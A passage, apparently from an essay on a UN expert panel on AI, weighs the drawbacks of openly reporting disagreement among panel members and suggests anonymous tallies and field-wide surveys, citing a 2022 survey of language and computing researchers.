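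Open disagreement also has drawbacks. Politicians can quote whichever expert suits them, and a view held by two members can look as well supported as one held by 38. The panel could reduce this problem by reporting how many members took each position, as long as individuals could remain anonymous.

The surveys Bommasani proposed would help here, though he meant them as a step towards consensus. Researchers who work on language and computing ran a survey of this kind in 2022, asking about industry influence, ethics and fears about highly capable AI. A panel can't use a survey to settle who is right, and many respondents may know little about the particular risk. But a survey would show whether a split among 40 panel members reflects the wider field or only how the UN chose them.
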